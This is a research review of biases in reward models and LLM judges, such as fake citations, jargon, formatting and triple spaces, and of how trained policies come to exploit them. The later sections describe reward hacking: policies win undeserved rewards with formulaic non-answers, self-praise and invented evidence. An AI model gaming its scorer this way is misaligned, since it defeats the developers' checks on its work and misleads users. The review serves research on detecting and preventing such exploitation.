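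The bias towards jargon isn't universal. In an earlier test, RM-Mistral-7B preferred plain legal answers to ones with heavier jargon. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a few scholarly terms raised the scores Llama-3.1-8B gave as a judge by an average of 0.17 points on a 10-point scale, with increases of 0.02 to 0.34 across nine datasets.

### Fake citations and confident wording in LLM judges

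Invented evidence misled even a strong LLM judge. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, built three sets of 500 pairs in which the presentation favours the wrong answer:

- **Authority.** The wrong answer cites made-up studies and institutions, and the right one has no such support.
- **Confidence.** The wrong answer uses phrases such as "It is definitively established that", and the right one uses "It is possible that".
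- **Formatting.** The wrong answer has headed steps and typeset equations, and the right one is plain text.

The researchers ran three judges with an ordinary prompt, then with a prompt that described the bias and warned against it. The table gives error rates with both prompts.

| Judge | Authority | Confidence | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.2% → 9.4% | 1.0% → 1.0% | 2.4% → 3.2% |
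| gpt-oss-120b | 28.8% → 17.2% | 7.6% → 4.0% | 4.8% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 49.0% → 25.2% | 7.2% → 3.6% | 8.8% → 9.2% |

The paper gives no error rates for the unedited answers, so some of these mistakes may be unrelated to the bias. But the authority and confidence pairs both come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and Claude Opus 4.6 got only 1% of the confidence pairs wrong. The questions can't be very hard for it, so most of its 21.2% error rate on the authority pairs must come from the way the answers were edited.

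The judges made few errors in the confidence tests, whereas reward models penalized doubt heavily. A judge that reasons before answering can check a claim, while a reward model scores it in one pass. The tests also used different questions and wording, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

The warning more than halved Claude's errors on authority, and the small increases for formatting amount to between two and four pairs out of 500. However, the fake citation is always in the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score perfectly. The test can't show whether the warning makes judges more discerning or just reverses the bias. Adding pairs in which the right answer has a genuine citation would show which is happening.

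Yin and colleagues also had each judge review its first verdict for the named bias and then decide again. This fixed only 28 of Claude's 106 mistakes on authority, compared with 62 for the warning. In its reviews, Claude typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still labelled its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. When the review prompt referred to "any systematic bias" without naming one, the error rate fell only from 21.2% to 19.2%. This version is more realistic for unexpected biases, since nobody can warn a judge about an attribute they haven't thought of.

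Xu and colleagues measured the effect of authority differently and found almost none. They had a language model insert a plausible academic citation into single answers, then compared the scores Llama-3.1-8B gave with and without it. The change ranged from −0.16 to +0.21 across nine datasets and averaged about 0.02. The edit was milder than in the other study, where the wrong answers also gained institutional references and scholarly jargon while the right ones stayed plain. A choice between two answers can also depend on a difference too small to change a whole-number score. Fake authority can evidently mislead a judge that has to choose, but adding a single citation does not reliably raise a score.

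### Formatting preferences that change direction

Researchers have tested formatting more than any other kind of bias, and its direction varies the most. Skywork-V2-8B favoured lists only in how-to guides. In tests by Wang and colleagues, exclamation marks lowered its reward by 1.02 on broad prompts and 0.64 on how-to guides, and emojis lowered it by 2.20 and 1.48.

Other reward models may instead favor exclamation marks. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) sorted ordinary test pairs by whether the better answer had more or fewer exclamation marks than the worse one. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM chose correctly in 90.8% of pairs when the better answer had more and 71.1% when it had fewer. For a smaller model based on Gemma, the figures were 94.3% and 85.6%. These aren't counterfactual pairs, and FsfairX shows a similar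 gap for length, so the exclamation marks may only be a sign of a longer answer.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on pairs drawn from human votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer. Accuracy averaged 32.8% over five reward models, ranging from 20.3% for RM-Mistral-7B to 50.7% for InternLM2-7B. Editing the last layer's weights to reduce the models' dependence on style raised the average by 18 points, to about 50%. The low scores show that these models rely on style, but they don't measure how often style misleads them, because the test set leaves out pairs in which style and quality agree.

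### Statements that name a demographic group

Kumar and colleagues found that an answer beginning with "I am a woman" beat the same answer without that opening in nearly every comparison. They didn't include a neutral opening such as "I am at work", so part of the effect may come from opening with any personal remark. The training data came from Reddit, where people often begin advice with something about themselves. Comparing two statements of identity avoids this problem. On legal advice, the reward model preferred "I am a woman" to "I am a man" in 90% of pairs and "I am black" to "I am white" in 79%.

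The direction of the bias depends on the training data. Reward models that learned from Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers preferred no statement of gender, which makes sense because a chatbot is neither a man nor a woman. They also preferred "I am white" to "I am black", the reverse of the Reddit result.

The study used seven base models, which had different preferences before training. For example, Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", and Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on the Reddit data, all seven had similar preferences. In the experiments by Christian and colleagues, however, base models kept their different leanings towards "love" or "freedom" after training on identical preference pairs. The results may differ because the Reddit votes contain a lot of information about personal openings, while ordinary preference pairs contain little about love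 and freedom. A base model's leaning would then persist mainly where the training data has little relevant information.

Kumar and colleagues trained all the reward models themselves, using an unusual format in which the model reads both answers together. Their results therefore show that common preference data can produce this bias, but they don't show whether the reward models developers download have it. In a test of LLM judges, Xu and colleagues added a note saying that an answer's author belonged to a well-regarded social group, which lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 0.19 on average.

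### Triple spaces and "Hope this helps!"

I found no retest of the triple-space bias. The closest work is by Wu and colleagues, who applied 28 edits to ten scorers, including an older Skywork reward model. Their spacing edit affected only punctuation marks, and they applied it to both responses, so the test doesn't show whether a scorer prefers the badly spaced version to the original. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applied the same edits to newly trained reward models, so it has the same limitation.

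A retest would be easy because a short script can triple the spaces in any response without a rewriter. The test should measure each topic separately, because gains on some topics and losses on others nearly cancelled out in Skywork-V2-8B. Testing the other Skywork-V2 models would show whether the bias comes from their shared training data or from the Llama base model.

No one has retested "Hope this helps!" either, and a reward for one stock phrase doesn't imply a reward for others. Wang and colleagues found that affirmative wording such as "Sure" lowered Skywork-V2-8B's reward by 0.48 on broad prompts and 0.86 on how-to guides. But when Xu and colleagues added a sentence claiming that the response had been "carefully revised and professionally refined", the scores from Llama-3.1-8B, acting as a judge, rose by 0.78 on average, far more than when they added a citation. This is a form of a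 known bias towards answers described as polished, so it supports the general idea that empty phrases can raise a score, but not the specific finding about "Hope this helps!"

### Which kinds of bias have independent support

In the table, confirmation means a different group measured the same kind of bias in another scorer. The effects are in different units, so they can't be compared between rows, and often not within a row.

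| Bias | Scorers tested | Largest effect | Smallest or opposite effect | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | More than ten reward models and six LLM judges | Lists chosen in 89.5% of pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Emojis lower Skywork-V2-8B's reward by 2.20 (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, but the direction varies |
| Confidence | Five reward models and three LLM judges | Hedging costs 30.6 points of accuracy (Fein and colleagues) | 1.0% error rate for Claude Opus 4.6 (Yin and colleagues) | Yes, for a penalty on doubt. Quantified uncertainty: **one model only** |
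| Authority or invented evidence | Skywork-V2-8B and four LLM judges | 49.0% error rate for Gemma 4 26B (Yin and colleagues) | Average score change of 0.02 for Llama-3.1-8B (Xu and colleagues) | Yes, in LLM judges. Rewards for unsourced quotations: **one model only** |
| Jargon | Six reward models and four LLM judges | Reward models conflict with people in over 50% of pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | RM-Mistral-7B prefers plain legal answers in 85.5% of pairs | Yes, but not in every scorer |
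| Stock phrases | Skywork-V2-8B | "Hope this helps!" adds up to 0.96 (Wang and colleagues) | Affirmative wording such as "Sure" lowers the reward by up to 0.86 (Wang and colleagues) | None found for "Hope this helps!": **one model only** |
| Spacing | Skywork-V2-8B | Triple spaces add 2.37 for conspiracy theories (Wang and colleagues) | They subtract 3.68 for workplace emails (Wang and colleagues) | None found: **one model only** |

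Much of the confirmation for reward models still comes from Skywork. Skywork trained three of the five models behind the hedging result, and all four models behind the jargon result were trained on its data. A fault in that data could appear in several models and look like a general property of reward models. The AllenAI model's 22.6-point penalty is good evidence that the bias against hedging extends beyond Skywork. The next jargon test should use strong reward models trained on other data.

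## Whether a model trained against a biased scorer learns the bias

A scorer's bias affects training only if the policy sometimes writes text that triggers it. Skywork-V2-8B gives many triple-spaced responses a higher score, but a policy that never writes triple spaces can't be rewarded for them. Wang and colleagues warn that, for this reason, a policy might not learn some of the biases they found. They didn't train a policy to test this.

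### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a prediction based on this point in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with an LLM judge as the only source of reward. The judge accepts or rejects each answer after comparing it with a reference answer. Some judges also accept certain near-empty or formulaic answers that contain no solution.

Before training, the researchers measured two rates for each of these patterns. The propensity is how often the policy writes the pattern, and the acceptance rate is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Then

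exposure = propensity × acceptance rate

Each training step used 256 responses, so multiplying the exposure by 256 gives the expected number of undeserved rewards per step at the start of training. Suppose the policy writes one pattern in 4% of its responses and the judge accepts it 61% of the time. That pattern receives 256 × 0.04 × 0.61 = 6.2 rewards per step. A second pattern, which the policy writes in 1% of its responses and the judge accepts 90% of the time, receives 2.3. A test of the judge alone would rank the second pattern as more dangerous, but the first is rewarded nearly three times as often.

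### Testing the prediction

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never writes such answers on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the 14 patterns in the study. Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so the same pattern was rare in one version and common in another while the judge's acceptance rate stayed fixed.

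The main experiment had 36 training runs with seven judges. Three runs were controls that used an unseeded policy. Twelve runs used easy problems, which the original policy solved in five to seven of eight attempts, and the rest used hard ones, which it solved in one or two of eight.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs, all of which used seeding and hard problems. In six further runs, the researchers seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. The table shows how often each measure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first.

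| Measure | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Two-pattern runs (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 | 2 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 4 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the first pattern exploited had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest propensity. The 12 runs are not fully independent because they start from only three seeded policies. But each of the nine two-pattern runs had its own starting policy, and exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in all nine.

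Acceptance rate alone does much better on the broader question of which patterns the policy exploits at all. Given one exploited and one unexploited pattern, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97.4% of the time, and acceptance rate 93.7% of the time. Testing only the judge is therefore still a useful first check.

Exposure also gives a rough idea of when exploitation will start. The researchers fitted this formula to the main runs, where x is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step:

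log(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 log(x)

The formula predicts that exploitation starts at about step 43 when x is 6.2 and at about step 119 when x is 2.3. In the two-pattern runs, exploitation started earlier, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

The runs used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that samples several answers to each problem and compares them with one another. An answer's influence on training, called its advantage, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For an accepted answer in a group of eight, where the judge accepts a share q of the answers, this is

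advantage = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer has an advantage of 2.47, compared with 0.35 for each accepted answer when the judge accepts seven. An undeserved reward therefore has a large effect on a policy that usually fails, because the policy gets few other rewards. Early in training, the judges that the policy could exploit accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems.

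A pattern also has to earn more than its group's average reward to spread. An acceptance rate of 61% is far above average on hard problems but slightly below average on easy ones, where the policy does as well or better by solving the problem. Some patterns on easy problems were expected to earn 9.4 undeserved rewards per step and still didn't spread. But the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

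The same reasoning explains why a policy can switch from the first pattern it exploits to another. Once the first pattern fills most of each group, the group's average acceptance rate approaches that pattern's rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can spread. In three of the runs with two patterns, the second began to spread 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. Exposure predicts which pattern the policy finds first, but a high acceptance rate matters more later, if the policy still writes the pattern.

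In the three unseeded controls, the policy did not exploit the judge within 300 steps, even though this judge was the easiest to exploit. A policy can therefore train against a seriously flawed judge for a while without exploiting the flaw. This evidence comes from one small policy and one kind of task. A larger policy might find flaws outside the 14 patterns, and a developer's fine-tuning data could accidentally make a policy more prone to exploiting a flaw.

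### How often models already show the Skywork attributes

Wang and colleagues checked what share of their original responses already had each attribute, which is close to measuring propensity. The table covers the ten confirmed biases and one attribute that failed the final test, claiming to have run a search. The last column is the share multiplied by the average change in reward across the three rewriters.

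| Attribute | Share of original responses | Share × average change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages gathering evidence | 16.5% | 0.20 |
| Praises vigilance | 33.1% | 0.19 |
| Claims to have run a search (not confirmed) | 14.8% | 0.17 |
| Suggests a mental health professional | 6.0% | 0.17 |
| Technical asides in brackets | 5.5% | 0.09 |
| Claims to "continuously learn" | 10.2% | 0.08 |
| Mistakes that get people caught | 5.5% | 0.07 |
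| Unsourced quotation from an official | 1.6% | 0.02 |
| Opens by promising objective analysis | 0.4% | 0.01 |
| Triple spaces between words | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| Checklist for reporting the behaviour | 0.0% | 0.00 |

This is only analogous to exposure, because a reward model gives a graded score instead of accepting or rejecting a response. The average change in reward therefore replaces the acceptance rate. The product still gives a rough idea of which biases a policy would encounter first. Praise of vigilance has one of the weakest effects on the reward but ranks near the top because a third of the responses already contain it. Triple spaces, the strangest bias, rank last.

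An attribute with a share of 0.0% may still occur. If each figure is based on about 250 responses, as in the final test, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%. The shares also apply only within a topic. If 1% of training prompts ask about the model's consciousness, answers to them that contain bracketed asides would make up only about 0.06% of all responses. A developer's own policy may also produce these attributes at quite different rates from the six open models that wrote these responses, so the count needs repeating for each policy. Repeating it takes only sampled responses and a language model to label them.

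### Bold text and lists

Researchers have tested formatting bias more directly, by following it from the preference data to the reward model and then to the policy. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started with about 71,600 preference pairs without bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred response had this formatting and the rejected response was the same text without it. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version of a response.

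| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 100 biased pairs were enough to create a clear preference for lists, and about 500 created a strong one for bold text. As with jargon, a high win rate doesn't show how much reward the formatting adds.

The researchers then used a reward model trained on data containing 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs to select responses and train a model. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. As n increased to 256, the share of chosen responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

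Training had a larger effect. The next table compares three ways of training a different model, which initially used bold text rarely: DPO on one batch of responses, DPO in three rounds with fresh responses each time, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method.

| Policy | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
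| DPO, one batch | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Three rounds of DPO amplified the bias more than one batch did, although both used the same number of queries to the reward model. In each new round the policy writes more bold text, so there is more of it for the reward model to reward. Even a rare attribute can spread. A round of 20,000 prompts with five responses each produces 100,000 responses, and at the unrounded starting rate of 0.37%, 370 of them contain bold text.

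The injected pairs probably don't account for the whole rise. Zhang and colleagues list two other policies that started from the same model but used reward models trained without the injected pairs. One used bold text in 41.5% of its responses and lists in 48.7%, while the other used bold text in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%. Ordinary preference data can evidently produce as much formatting as deliberate tampering. The policy with the injected bias also improved on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, so a developer who watched only that score would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.2% to 33.1% over the three rounds.

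### Biases added to an LLM judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared how quickly a policy finds different biases. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the score if the response had a chosen feature. The researchers tracked the two scores separately, so they could see when the total rose but the rubric score did not.

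In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on instruction following and on medical questions, with a bonus for one of four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular structure. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and feature.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
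| Instructions | Structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Blessings | – | Never |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Structure | – | Never |

The odds ratio describes the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value of 0.53 means that the odds of self-praise were about half as high in responses that did the task well as in the others. Exploitation tended to begin later when the ratio was lower, probably because a feature spreads along with the good responses that contain it, while the low scores of poor responses slow its spread. Exposure misses this effect because it counts rewards without accounting for what else the rewarded responses have in common. The pattern is tentative because it rests on only six cases.

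Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the policy missed the other two bonuses because the features were too rare in those tasks. This would fit the idea that a policy must encounter a feature during training to learn a bias toward it, but they did not test the explanation by deliberately introducing the features.

A policy also has to be able to produce a feature reliably. When told to include each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded 95% to 100% of the time for three of them but only 66% for the structure. The structure also spread much more slowly than the others once exploitation began. Triple spaces should be easy to produce once a policy has started, so the main obstacle to learning them is their rarity.

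Exploiting the bonus could leave the policy worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. These experiments gave the policy a large bonus every time the feature appeared. A natural bias that varies from one response to the next, like most of those in Skywork-V2-8B, would probably spread more slowly.

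### A keyword tied to good answers

A policy can also learn an odd habit from a scorer that doesn't favour that habit. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a policy to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing "can you": good ones that mentioned "AI" and poor ones that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by quality and preferred the good ones. A reward model trained on those rankings also learned to favour the word "AI". When two answers were otherwise similar, the reward model gave the one with "AI" the higher score 76.9% of the time, while GPT-4.1 preferred the one without it 79.4% of the time.

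Training with either PPO or DPO raised the share of the policy's responses that mentioned "AI" from 19.4% to 100%. Best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%. Hahm and colleagues then repeated the sampling with four outside reward models, all of which preferred the answer without the keyword when two answers were otherwise similar. The keyword still became more common, because this policy's better answers tended to contain it. When they trained a policy whose answers were equally good with and without "AI", the keyword did not become more common.

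That result shows a limitation of the counterfactual-pair method. An attribute that doesn't affect the reward in matched pairs can still become more common during training if the policy's best answers happen to have it.

In the test most relevant to biased scorers, the researchers took two ordinary models, without the planted link between the keyword and quality, and trained them against reward models that had learned the bias. Mentions of "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The bias passed from the reward model to the policy, but far more weakly than in the policy built to show it. It is still unknown whether normal training produces such a link between quality and an unwanted habit.

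### Fake citations

Skywork-V2-8B rewards invented quotations, so training against scorers like it might teach models to invent evidence. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for signs of this in released models. Naboulsi preregistered the hypotheses and analyses, then put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models from successive stages of training.

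Models that had been through post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into a chatbot, invented sources far more often than raw models. Asking for citations raised the estimated share of responses with a fabricated one from 34% to 74% in post-trained models, but lowered it from 9% to under 1% in raw models. Part of this difference arises because raw models often ignore instructions and cite nothing, while post-trained models are more likely to follow the request. One raw model added later, Qwen2.5-72B, also fabricated citations more often when asked for them.

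Most of the increase in fabrication came before preference training, which makes reward less likely to be the main cause. The first stage of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and no scorer rewards its own responses. After that stage alone, the odds of fabrication were already 10 times those of the raw models. After DPO they were 17 times as high as in the raw models, so preference training may account for some of the increase. The final stage added nothing further.

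Naboulsi also built a scorer that used only surface features of citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It preferred the final version of a model to the raw version in 86% of pairs. The figure fell to 52% when both responses had the same number of citations, so the preference came mostly from citation count. An unchecked preference for sources could therefore reward fabrication, but nobody had trained these models against this scorer.

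Naboulsi's answer is "possibly, but not proven", because the study never varied the reward and so couldn't test whether rewarding invented evidence leads models to invent more of it. The study does suggest how supervised fine-tuning and a biased scorer could combine. If fine-tuning teaches a model to produce sources it can't verify, the model becomes more likely to invent evidence, and a scorer that favours invented evidence then has more of it to reward.

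Testing whether a model learns this bias would take two copies of one fine-tuned model. One would be trained against Skywork-V2-8B as it is, and the other against a version corrected to stop rewarding unsourced quotations. If invented quotations became more common only in the first copy, the scorer's bias would be the cause. Counting invented quotations before training would also show whether exposure predicts the result for a reward model as well as it did for LLM judges.
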